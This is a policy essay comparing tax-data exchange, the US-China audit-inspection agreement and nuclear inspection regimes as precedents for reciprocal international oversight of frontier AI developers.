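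Some U.S. states also profit from secrecy by registering companies whose owners stay anonymous. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury. But the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025, so the federal government again lacks much of the ownership information that the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) would require it to send to other governments.

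Finally, the United States already had the information it wanted. In April 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, considered whether the country should replace FATCA with the CRS and did not recommend it. In its report, which Noked quotes, the GAO found that foreign banks would benefit from having one system instead of two. But it also found that the cost to American banks was unknown and that the IRS risked losing information about citizens living abroad. The GAO added that joining would give the IRS no additional information about accounts in the United States.

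Noked's criticism of the point about citizens is persuasive. The CRS lets each country define its own tax residents, and the US government considers all its citizens tax residents. The OECD's handbook accepts that definition. Foreign banks would therefore still report the accounts of an American living in Paris to both France and the United States. Noked also points out that the foreign branches of American banks already comply with the CRS, so the government could have collected cost estimates from them.

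He also objects that the GAO left out what other countries would gain, the promise in Article 6(1), and the American interest in not hosting tax evaders. This is a fair criticism of policy, but the omission also helps explain the outcome. The GAO asked what the IRS would gain from joining, and with FATCA in place the answer was almost nothing. Any government with a good unilateral alternative will get a similar answer if it considers only its own gains.

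### Why the European Union and China joined

European governments had no comparable alternative. None could easily have imposed a 30% tax on the world's banks by itself, and their taxpayers hid money in one another's countries as well as in Switzerland and the Caribbean. The five that helped write the FATCA model had already agreed to seek a common standard.

Luxembourg and Austria had resisted automatic exchange of bank data for years, but as EU members they had less choice. Under a 2011 EU directive, a member state that cooperates with an outside country more widely than the directive requires may not refuse the same cooperation to another member that asks for it. Once Luxembourg agreed to send account data to the United States, it could hardly refuse to send it to Germany. In December 2014 the EU made the common standard binding on all its members.

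China endorsed the May 2014 declaration and began exchanging data in 2018. The Ghana Revenue Authority's *List of Reportable Jurisdictions for the 2026 CRS Exchanges* (2026) includes China alongside France and Germany, so Ghanaian banks now identify Chinese residents' accounts for Beijing. The Chinese government has said less about its motives than the Europeans did. It most likely joined because it taxes its residents on their worldwide income and a good deal of private Chinese wealth is held in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. China probably gave up little by joining, because its controls on moving money make it an awkward place for foreigners to hide savings.

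China's decision to join the common standard is modest evidence that Beijing will accept reciprocal disclosure when the information concerns private citizens and the exchange favours China. The standard does not involve on-site inspectors from rival states, so China's participation is weak evidence of whether it would open an AI laboratory to them.

### Market power or domestic politics?

The best-known explanation based on power comes from the political scientist Lukas Hakelberg. *The Hypocritical Hegemon* (2020) argues that Washington could impose reporting on the rest of the world and exempt its own banks because no other government controls such large financial and consumer markets. Hakelberg attributes Washington's aims to American domestic politics and its success to market size. A simpler version of the argument leaves out domestic politics and holds that the United States stayed out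 because nobody could make it join.

The European Union's attempt to pressure the United States supports the argument from power. The EU keeps a blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions. In 2017 it was willing to list South Korea over tax breaks that only foreigners could claim, and South Korea agreed to abolish them. European officials then indicated that the EU would add the United States if it did not commit to the CRS by June 2019. Noked thought the threat was credible and described how Europe might impose its own withholding tax on American banks. When the EU updated the list that June, it included American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, but not the United States.

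Swiss banks had at least as much to lose from disclosure as banks in Florida, and bank secrecy had deep political support in Switzerland, but Switzerland still gave in. Domestic opposition therefore can't by itself explain why the United States held out.

But market power does not explain why the US government behaved differently at different times and in different fields. If market power alone had decided the matter, the Obama administration would have had no reason to ask Congress for reciprocity. It may have made those requests only as gestures, knowing that Congress would refuse. The 2012 rule on deposit interest is harder to dismiss as a gesture, because the Treasury imposed a real burden on American banks and defended the rule in court.

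The United States has joined another OECD exchange. Large multinational companies must report their profits, taxes and staff in each country where they operate, and governments share these country-by-country reports with one another. Orbitax's *U.S. IRS Reviews CbC Report Exchange Status with No Changes* (2026) counts 53 American agreements in operation. The Treasury introduced the reports through regulations under an existing statute, without needing a new law. American companies also had a reason to accept them, because if the IRS had not collected the reports, other governments could have demanded them from the companies' local subsidiaries, one country at a time.

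Market power and domestic politics are both needed to explain why the United States stayed out of the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Market power let the country stay out with little penalty, so Congress never had to choose between keeping foreign depositors and avoiding foreign retaliation. Whether the country used that freedom depended on what the Treasury could do without Congress and on which American firms would gain or lose. For AI, this suggests that a willing president may not be enough, and that developers' attitudes will matter as much as diplomats'.

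### The crypto-asset framework as a test

The OECD's newer Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework gives some idea of how fixed the American position is. Completed in 2023, it covers digital assets such as bitcoin, most of which fall outside the CRS. Crypto exchanges and other service providers must report their customers' transactions to the local tax authority, which sends the data to the customer's home country. The framework has been in force in the United Kingdom since January 2026, and Macfarlanes' *The Crypto Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* (2026) gives 31 May 2027 as the first reporting deadline there.

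The United States has said that it will take part. It joined more than 70 governments in a statement of support, and a White House working group recommended participation in July 2025. KPMG's *White House working group publishes crypto report* (2025) explains that the Treasury would act under section 6045, the existing tax code section on broker reporting. Forbes' *Offshore Crypto* (2025) reported in November that the Treasury had submitted regulations to do this. The recommendation and the regulations came from the Trump administration, which had walked out of negotiations on a United Nations tax convention in February 2025, so they hardly reflect general support for international tax bodies.

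The United States has committed to exchanging data but has not yet started. An earlier OECD list had it starting by 2028. A table from Japan's National Tax Agency (2026), current to 1 January, lists 48 jurisdictions as starting in 2027, 27 in 2028, and only the United States in 2029. The Block's *Switzerland approves 57 jurisdictions for crypto data exchange from 2028* (2026) reports that 53 jurisdictions had signed the agreement governing the exchange by late November 2025. CoinGeek named the United States among the notable jurisdictions that had not signed.

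The United States may also take part on narrower terms. The working group wanted no new reporting duties for decentralised finance, in which people trade through software without a conventional broker. The Tax Adviser notes that this appears inconsistent with the framework, which covers anyone who has control or sufficient influence over a trading platform. If other governments accept the exception, some American platforms could avoid reporting that their foreign competitors must do.

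Even so, the plan suggests that the United States does not simply refuse to join common standards. It probably treats this one differently from the CRS because of what it would gain. Congress wrote FATCA before crypto exchanges mattered, and the law does not clearly cover all of them, so the United States can't be sure of getting data on Americans' foreign crypto accounts by itself. EY (2025) notes that it would receive such data under the plan. The Treasury also believes it can act without a new statute. Mainland China does not appear in the Japanese table, although Hong Kong plans to begin in 2028. If both plans hold, the United States will take part and mainland China will not, the reverse of their positions on bank accounts.

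Members of these systems can also choose whom they share data with. The Block reports that Switzerland approved 57 potential partners for crypto data in November 2026 but will check each one's confidentiality and data security before sending anything. A similar rule would be easy to write for AI incident reports, but the United States and China would probably each fail the other's check.

### Werfel's argument from FATCA to AI

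Danny Werfel led the IRS briefly during the first wave of FATCA agreements and again from 2023 to 2025. In *Don't Let the US Sit Out AI's Version of the Olympics*, Werfel (2025) draws on both periods to argue that the United States should help write international AI rules. He warns against repeating what happened in recent talks on taxing multinational companies, when deadlock at home kept the United States from engaging fully and other countries imposed their own taxes on American technology firms. His example of success is FATCA, under which dozens of countries agreed to share account data. Their cooperation led to the CRS.

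Werfel does not mention that the United States never joined the CRS, and the omission weakens his lesson. FATCA was a success for the United States partly because the country gave so little in return. Switzerland, whose agreement Werfel singles out as a breakthrough, originally signed a Model 2 agreement under which it received no automatic data in return. The CRS also counts against his fear that countries absent from the negotiations must live with rules others write. The United States shaped the standard more than any member did just by legislating first, and its domestic banks escaped the standard's duties. An American official who took FATCA as a guide to AI might reasonably conclude that the United States should pass a strong domestic law and let others copy it.

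The larger problem with the analogy is that bank-account information is much less sensitive for a state than information about frontier AI. When the IRS tells Germany what a German earned from a Miami bank account, no American weapon or network becomes easier to attack. The burden falls on banks and their customers. A report on an unreleased model's offensive cyber skills, however, could help a rival directly. The United States declined to match what it asked of others even though sharing account data posed almost no risk to the state, so in this respect the precedent probably makes reciprocal AI oversight look easier than it would be.

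In another respect, the bank-account case makes AI oversight look harder to achieve than it is. FATCA gave the United States nearly everything the CRS could have offered, but American chip controls are a much weaker substitute for AI oversight, because China can make its own chips, whereas a Swiss bank could not create a second dollar market.

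## Company audits: China admitted US inspectors after a threat to its stock listings

For most of two decades, China kept American inspectors away from the accounting firms that audit its US-listed companies. It let them in during 2022, after Congress passed a law that would have removed those companies from American stock markets if China kept refusing. The inspectors then read records that Beijing had long treated as a national security matter. The case is good evidence of how China responds when a rival asks for intrusive access and can punish a refusal.

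### What the inspectors wanted and why China refused

An auditor checks a company's accounts and keeps working papers that record which bank balances it confirmed, which contracts it read, and what managers said when the figures didn't match. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, oversees the board. PCAOB inspectors pick a sample of a firm's audits and read the papers to see whether the auditor did the work. They need complete papers because missing pages could hide a skipped check, such as a bank balance the auditor never confirmed.

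The Act covers any firm that audits a company listed in the United States. A Shanghai firm with a client on Nasdaq must therefore register with the PCAOB and submit to its inspections.

China objected on grounds of sovereignty and secrecy. Its securities law forbids foreign regulators from investigating or gathering evidence directly on the mainland, and forbids anyone there from sending them securities documents without approval. Officials also argued that audit papers could contain state secrets. This was more plausible for a state oil company, whose papers might describe reserves or government contracts, than for a restaurant chain.

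Years of talks achieved little. PCAOB chairman James Doty described a meeting planned for July 2011 as the start of "accelerated efforts", Journal of Accountancy reported. American staff later observed audit inspections in China, and Doty thought further talks could produce a "major breakthrough", according to China Economic Review's *US sees "breakthrough" in auditing China*. A 2013 memorandum let the PCAOB request papers for particular investigations but not carry out regular inspections. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) describes years of further negotiation.

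The politics changed in April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had apparently invented about $300 million in sales. The Senate unanimously passed a delisting bill the next month. By August, China had reportedly offered a trial joint inspection of a state-owned company (Nicodemus, 2020), but Congress still passed the bill in December.

### How the 2020 Act works

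Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government's position prevents it from "completely" inspecting or investigating audit firms in that country. If so, the SEC identifies every listed company that used one of those firms to audit its annual report. An identified company must show that no foreign government owns or controls it, and must name any Chinese Communist Party officials on its board.

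Under the original Act, if the SEC identified a company for three years in a row, it had to ban trading in the company's shares, both on exchanges and over the counter. The company could end the ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB could inspect. If it then went back to one that the PCAOB couldn't inspect, a second ban would last at least five years.

The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, so the earliest bans would have come in 2024. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* estimated that roughly 200 companies, together worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, were at risk of a ban.

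President Biden signed a law on 29 December 2022 that cut the three years to two. If the PCAOB determined in December 2026 that it could once again not inspect audit firms in China, the SEC would identify the affected companies from the annual reports they file in 2027 and 2028, and trading in their shares could stop in 2028. China had signed the inspection agreement four months before the shorter deadline became law, so the law itself can't explain why China gave way. But Chinese officials knew that the deadline might move, because the Senate had voted to shorten it in 2021.

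The threat was credible partly because carrying it out required no political decision. Once the PCAOB had made its finding and the required years had passed, the SEC could not exempt a company. By contrast, the European Union's threat to blacklist the United States over bank-account data required a new decision by its member governments, which they never made.

### What the two sides agreed in August 2022

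On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and China's Ministry of Finance. The SEC's *Statement of Protocol* explains that two further protocols cover inspections and investigations. The parties did not publish the text, so outsiders must rely on the summaries each side released, which differ in important places.

The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), from the day of signing, states that the board alone selects the firms, audits and possible violations it will examine, and that Chinese authorities have no say. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* found hints of a narrower reading in the Chinese statements. The Chinese regulator stressed that inspectors would look at a sample, so it might resist inspection of certain firms. It also stressed that the inspections concerned auditors,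 not the listed companies, so it might try to withhold information about the companies.

The two governments were furthest apart on what inspectors could see. The PCAOB said its inspectors could see complete working papers and had the right to keep information as needed. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* quotes SEC guidance that the agreement lets no one withhold or black out any part of the audit documents for any reason. *Cooperation and win-win results*, in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, said companies would not have to provide papers related to national economic security. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in Xinmin Evening News (2022), said each side must do its best to assist the other "within the scope permitted by law". Chinese law restricts the export of secrets, so that phrase could be read as preserving the old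 objection.

Both accounts could be true if the secrets never reached the auditors. Chinese rules require a company to get official approval before it gives state secrets to an accounting firm. Inspectors can therefore read an auditor's entire file without seeing what the company withheld from the auditor.

The agreement provides a form of managed access to restricted material, such as personal data. Davis Polk expected inspectors to examine this material on a "view only" basis, without taking a copy. The PCAOB may pass other information to the SEC in the normal way. According to Beijing Review, Chinese officials would obtain the papers and hand them over after advance coordination. This preserved the principle that no foreign agency collects documents directly in China, but it also let Chinese officials see what the Americans had asked for.

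The PCAOB also gained direct access to the people who had worked on each audit, for interviews and formal testimony.

The first inspections took place in Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own legal system. The South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection* reports that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. This compromise let the Americans read the mainland records while Beijing could still say that no foreign inspector had worked on the mainland.

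### The first inspections

Between September and November 2022, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong.

The PCAOB tried to choose audits that China would find hard to release. According to its December *FACT SHEET* (2022), staff listed the kinds of audit to which China had previously denied access, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries, and chose from that list. They began with five audits. They later added two in which the inspected firms had done part of the work for another auditor, one at each firm, and an eighth because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. Inspectors also asked for papers to be transferred at the midpoint and again at the end, to see whether China would meet both deadlines, and it did. On 15 December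 the board voted to withdraw its findings against China.

The board was judging its own work, and its leaders had an incentive to declare success. It also inspected only eight audits, which provide little evidence about the more than 30 Chinese firms registered with it. But the Chinese authorities would have had trouble preparing for the test if they had wanted to hide something, because neither they nor the firms learned which audits the inspectors wanted until after the agreement was signed.

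The results, published in May 2023, make it more likely that the access was real, because inspectors shown only selected or doctored papers would probably have found far fewer problems. Nicodemus reported that seven of the eight audits had serious deficiencies: all four at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC. A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion; the company's accounts may still be accurate. The rate can't be applied to Chinese audits in general, since the inspectors look for risky ones. The PCAOB also said it often finds as many problems when it first inspects in a country.

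The inspections also led to penalties. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million over staff cheating on internal training tests. In *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*, Erica Williams, who then chaired the board, attributed both cases directly to what inspectors had learned the year before and also credited the 2020 Act.

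### Four years of access

Inspections have continued, and China has since allowed them on the mainland. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched his inspectors work in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that he met the head of the securities commission and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing on 14 October. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes the trip as the first mainland visit by a PCAOB chairman since the agreement took effect, and reports that the Americans insisted they would not lower their standards there.

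Doubts in Washington have also grown. In February 2025 President Trump promised in an investment policy memorandum to examine whether companies covered by the Act were meeting adequate auditing standards. A year later the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for a newly appointed board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. No public finding has confirmed those suspicions.

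A Chinese company can get around the system without China breaking the agreement. It can hire a lead auditor in the United States or Singapore, which then relies on accountants in China for much of the work. In September 2022 the SEC's acting chief accountant warned audit firms about the "special challenges" of taking on such clients (Journal of Accountancy, *SEC to auditors*, 2022).

American politics may threaten the inspections as much as Chinese resistance does. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. The SEC (2026) then cut the board's budget for the year by 9.4%, to $362 million. A monitoring body needs money and staff every year, and a government that fought hard for access can later lose interest in paying for inspections.

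### A reciprocal agreement with traffic in one direction

The Chinese regulator listed reciprocity first among the agreement's main points. The agreement's terms bind both sides equally, and Chinese officials may inspect and investigate accounting firms in the United States just as Americans may in China. This right does not appear in the PCAOB's August fact sheet.

There is no public sign that China has used its right to inspect American audit firms. A Chinese regulator would want to inspect one mainly if it audited a company listed in China, and mainland exchanges list practically no American companies. By contrast, more than 280 Chinese companies were listed in the United States when the two governments signed the agreement. The two countries therefore had equal rights on paper, but nearly all the information went to the United States and nearly all the burden fell on China. The United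 States could grant China these rights without exposing anything it cared about.

Several European governments had also kept the PCAOB out, and they secured more in return for admitting it than China did. EU law lets audit papers go to a foreign regulator only under reciprocal arrangements, but Sarbanes-Oxley prevented the PCAOB from sharing its own confidential findings with regulators abroad. Congress removed that obstacle in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the PCAOB then reached agreements with Britain in 2011, Germany in 2012, France in 2013 and Belgium only in 2021. European regulators typically inspect jointly with the PCAOB, and EU law lets a member state refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty or security.

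Congress changed American law so that the United States could share inspection findings with European regulators in return, though it had refused to reciprocate on bank accounts. Sharing these findings did not threaten American banks' deposits, and it kept the big accounting firms' European branches from facing conflicting laws. In practice, China's agreement includes no comparable American concession. It also has no published security exclusion, and the 2020 Act would punish China for invoking one.

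### Did the threat work, or had China already removed its secrets?

American officials credit the Act with securing access. The PCAOB said in its December fact sheet that Congress gave it the leverage to do so, and the timing supports this. A decade of talks had produced no regular inspections, but within two years of the Act, China was handing over complete files. The PCAOB opened three investigations in March 2022, and the Chinese regulator started helping with its document requests in April, before China signed the agreement. Beijing Review condemned the law as an attempt to contain China's growth, but it too presented the agreement as a way to end the delisting crisis.

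Sceptics can argue that China took its most sensitive companies off the American market and then let inspectors see what remained. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The two biggest Chinese state airlines listed in the United States followed in January 2023. New Chinese rules had also required internet companies with data on more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad.

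The departures don't mean that China gave up little. Delisting doesn't erase an auditor's earlier papers, and the PCAOB says it selected audits of large state-owned companies for inspection in 2022. The companies that stayed included Alibaba, which holds data on hundreds of millions of people. China had also refused inspections of private companies' audits, so removing seven state companies doesn't explain why it let inspectors see the rest.

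The most likely explanation is that the threat of expulsion from US markets forced China to make a decision, and the voluntary departures of some of its most important companies made that decision easier to accept. The threat worked on companies that valued a US listing more than Beijing valued their secrecy. For the others, China accepted the loss of their US listings.

### What carries over to AI developers' records

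The agreement is a usable model for checking the records behind an AI safety claim. If a Chinese developer reported that its new model can't help anyone make a pathogen, American inspectors could choose which test runs to examine, read the full logs on a screen in Hong Kong or Singapore, and question the people who ran the tests. They would leave with a written finding but no copy of the model's dangerous answers. China has already accepted each of these steps for audit papers.

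Instead of inspecting developers, inspectors could check outside auditors, such as those the White House Accord's signatories are to hire. A foreign inspector who reviewed an auditor's files would learn less about the model than one who tested it. But accountants follow detailed standards on what a working paper must contain, and AI auditors have no standards as settled. Without them, a developer could leave unfavorable results out of the file, and inspectors with "complete access" would not know that the results were missing.

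The threat to stock listings would be harder to use for AI oversight. Alibaba and Baidu develop AI models and have American listings, but DeepSeek is privately owned and a Chinese military laboratory has no shares. Washington's control over chips affects more developers, though China can partly replace those chips. Beijing can't put pressure on American frontier developers by threatening to close its market, because they barely sell there.

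China's way of protecting its most sensitive companies is also a poor precedent for AI. Investors could still rely on better audits of Alibaba after PetroChina left the US stock market. But an AI agreement that let each government withdraw its most sensitive developers would not cover the models the other side most wanted to know about, and those developers would go on training them.

The United States would also give up more by offering reciprocity on AI than it did on audits. The audit agreement gave Chinese inspectors a right they had almost no reason to use. Equal rights to inspect AI developers would let Chinese officials into OpenAI and Anthropic, where they would find much to inspect.

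## Nuclear inspection: what the nuclear powers accepted from an agency and from each other

For four decades the Soviet Union refused to let American inspectors search its territory for weapons. In December 1987 it signed a treaty that let them into its missile bases the following summer. The United States had meanwhile opened civilian nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although no treaty obliged it to. Washington decides which plants the IAEA may see and excludes any with military significance, whereas the 1987 treaty let American and Soviet inspectors count each other's missiles.

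The missile treaties are probably a better guide than the IAEA to what the United States and China would face, because each country mainly wants to know about the other's most dangerous systems. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI", such as Belfield's, are modeled on the agency.

### Why the United States offered its civilian plants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, treats its members unequally. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep their arsenals. Every other member promises never to acquire such weapons and must place all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The safeguards work much like an audit. A plant's operator declares the plant's design and keeps an account of the uranium and plutonium that enter and leave. Inspectors check the account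 against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

In 1967, while diplomats were still drafting the treaty, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this inequality. Their complaint was largely commercial, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. They argued that inspectors would interfere with efficient operation and might take trade secrets, while American competitors went uninspected. West Germany had much to lose because it hoped to export reactors.

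The Europeans also had their own inspectorate, Euratom. According to a declassified history from the U.S. Department of State (2018), Euratom owned all the civilian fissile material in its member countries. Even host-country officials needed Euratom's permission to enter four plants. The NPT would add a second inspectorate, whose staff might include Soviet citizens.

President Johnson tried to break the deadlock on 2 December 1967. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. Once safeguards were in force under the treaty, he would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". According to a newspaper report from the time in Papers Past, New Zealand's online archive, the offer covered more than 80 reactors. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

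The bureau says the two offers did much to win over the main industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan both publicly stressed the offers' importance. But the offers were not enough by themselves. West Germany ratified the NPT only in 1975, and Japan in 1976.

Johnson had a stronger reason to reciprocate on nuclear inspection than later administrations had on bank accounts. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would have achieved little without the countries most able to build them, and no American law could make those countries sign. The burden was also small, since American companies would face the same nuisance as their competitors and the weapons laboratories would face none.

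### How the voluntary agreement works

The American agreement with the IAEA took effect in December 1980, after the Senate approved it unanimously. The United States alone decides which plants are eligible and gives a list to the IAEA, which chooses for itself which ones to inspect. In choosing, the IAEA must take care not to burden one American company more than its competitors. It inspects the chosen plants under the same procedures it uses at similar plants in states without nuclear weapons. It can also put other plants under a lighter regime, in which the operator supplies design information and accounts but receives no routine inspections.

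The United States applies the national security exclusion by removing facilities from the list. Under Article 1(b), it may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". Suppose an American company makes fuel for power stations and then wins a contract to make submarine fuel in the same building. The government can remove the plant from the list and notify the IAEA, which has no vote. The United States may also move uranium from an inspected plant to one that is closed to inspectors, which would be a serious breach of Japan's obligations if Japan did it.

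The exclusion can be this broad because the NPT allows the United States to make nuclear weapons, so moving uranium from a civilian plant to a bomb factory breaks no American promise. The IAEA can confirm only that material in the plants it selected stayed in peaceful use or left by the agreed procedure.

Other clauses protect commercial secrets. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any other government. If the United States asks, the agency must study especially sensitive designs on American premises and leave them there. The American audit inspectors later agreed to a similar limit on some Chinese records, which they could read but not copy.

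The first American list had more than 200 plants. In 1981 the IAEA picked two power reactors and a fuel factory for full inspection, and until 1988 it switched to different plants about every two years. Its most intrusive work was at a plant in Ohio that used gas centrifuges to enrich uranium, a technology that can also produce material for bombs. From August 1983 until the project ended in 1985, inspectors had a limited right to enter the centrifuge halls unannounced. So the United States did expose some valuable technology, at least where its competitors had to do the same.

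The IAEA selected so few plants largely because of money. When nearly 50 governments met in 1970 and 1971 to negotiate the details of safeguards, they realised that the United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear states together. Inspecting all the American and British plants would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants of advanced design or those that mattered to international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany agreed, although the last two had complained loudest about unequal treatment. They had wanted assurance that inspection would not handicap their industries, and inspecting a small sample of American plants was enough to reassure them.

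The exclusion has also narrowed. In 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would submit nuclear material it no longer needed for defence to IAEA safeguards. The agency then gained access to weapons-related uranium in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State.

### The Additional Protocol and the sites that inspectors actually see

Ordinary safeguards concentrate on the material a state declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly pursued a bomb, partly in buildings near ones the IAEA had visited for years. The agency's members responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it reports on a wider range of activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. The state also grants "complementary access", or short-notice visits to places beyond those where it has declared nuclear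 material.

The United States accepted the whole model text but added the national security exclusion and a right to manage access around sensitive items. In the implementing law, Congress found that American participation is "completely voluntary". The law also requires the owner's consent or a warrant before inspectors enter private premises. The United States signed its protocol in 1998, but Congress took years over these terms, and the protocol came into force in 2009. Foreign inspection of American AI companies would raise the same question of private property and would probably need a similar law.

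Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) compares the protocols of the five nuclear-weapon states and lists the sites under safeguards in each.

| State | Voluntary agreement first in force | Additional Protocol first in force | Complementary access | Sites under safeguards, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1980 | 2009 | Similar to that in non-nuclear states | 1 |
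| Britain | 1978 | 2004 | Limited | 3 |
| France | 1981 | 2004 | Limited | 3 |
| Russia | 1985 | 2007 | None | 1 |
| China | 1989 | 2002 | None | 2 |

China's and Russia's agreements are narrower than the American and British ones, which cover every nuclear plant except those with a security role. China, Russia and France offer only the plants they choose. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) observes that President Johnson's hopes of equal treatment gave way to political and economic realities. Under their Additional Protocols, Russia and China supply information but do not give inspectors the right to visit further sites. In 2022, Russia had one safeguarded site, a storage facility, and China had two, a power reactor and an enrichment plant.

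Very few sites are under safeguards in any of the five nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA's *Annual Report for 2019* (2020) lists 125 facilities in Japan, 67 in Germany and 11 in the five nuclear-weapon states combined. The United States had more than 90 working power reactors that year, but its only listed site was a storage facility. By 2023 the five states had 10 of the 724 facilities under safeguards worldwide, according to the IAEA. The agency does not publish how many inspections it carries out in these countries.

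The site count understates inspectors' access to separated plutonium, which is among the easiest materials to turn into a bomb. In 2023 about 90% of the separated plutonium under safeguards outside reactor cores was in the nuclear-weapon states, most of it presumably at the large French reprocessing plant and the British stores. France also lets Euratom inspect every plant that holds civilian nuclear material, so it accepts far more inspection from a European inspectorate than from the global one.

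The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect the limits of the voluntary agreements. For 2022, the agency found that material in the selected plants had remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn as the agreements allow. Hiroshima for Global Peace reports that the agency ruled out such withdrawals in France, Russia and Britain, but not in the United States or China. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, still demands that all five states accept safeguards on everything, as its own members must.

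Washington could copy the voluntary offer for AI with little risk. It might list American developers' commercial data centres, leave out any with military customers, and invite an international body to inspect a few. That could reassure countries such as Japan or Germany that oversight would not put their own companies at a disadvantage. It would do little to reassure Beijing, which would be most interested in the unlisted sites.

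### Forty years of Soviet refusal

The United States first proposed international inspection of Soviet territory in 1946. Bernard Baruch, its delegate at the United Nations, called for an authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect freely in every country, and punish violators without a Security Council veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted a ban before controls and treated wide-ranging inspection as interference in its affairs. It had reason to be suspicious of the American sequence, because it would have had to open the country and stop its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs.

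At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed a simpler bargain, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed this "Open Skies" plan as spying. Its terms were reciprocal, but the United States would have learned more from it. Soviet officers could already learn a lot about American bases from newspapers, maps and congressional hearings, while American officials knew very little about Soviet ones. Eisenhower later said he had been sure that Moscow would refuse.

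The United States soon obtained much of the aerial photography it had asked for, without Soviet consent. Its U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and in August 1960 its first successful photographic satellite covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. Open Skies eventually became a treaty, signed in 1992 by NATO countries and former members of the Soviet bloc. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021. American officials accused Russia of restricting flights over some areas, and the United States already had better pictures from satellites.

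The main dispute over a nuclear test ban was how many on-site inspections to allow. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air, but small underground tests looked much like earthquakes. The Americans and British therefore wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. An official history in the LBJ Presidential Library (2025) records that by April 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, along with seven automatic seismic stations. The Soviet Union had offered two or three inspections and would not go higher.

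The two sides were only four or five visits a year apart, but they disagreed about what the visits were for. Washington wanted enough of them to make cheating risky, and President Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. Khrushchev considered any inspection a political concession, and had made his offer believing that the Americans would settle for three. In August 1963 the two sides agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each could monitor from outside, and left out underground tests. Moscow then withdrew its offer and said that a complete ban would need no inspections.

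Arms control followed the same approach for the next two decades. The strategic arms agreements of 1972 limited missile launchers that satellites could count, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. This let the superpowers limit weapons without admitting inspectors, but only weapons they could see from above.

### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were hard to monitor from space because the Soviet SS-20 travelled on a truck and cruise missiles were small enough to hide in an ordinary building. Satellite images could show a missile being destroyed but could not establish that no others remained.

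Each side therefore declared how many missiles it had and where. Inspectors checked these declarations at the start, watched the missiles being destroyed, and confirmed afterwards that the bases had closed. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits to declared sites over 13 years, with a limit of 20 a year at first and fewer later. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia to check what came through the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in all, 1,846 of them Soviet.

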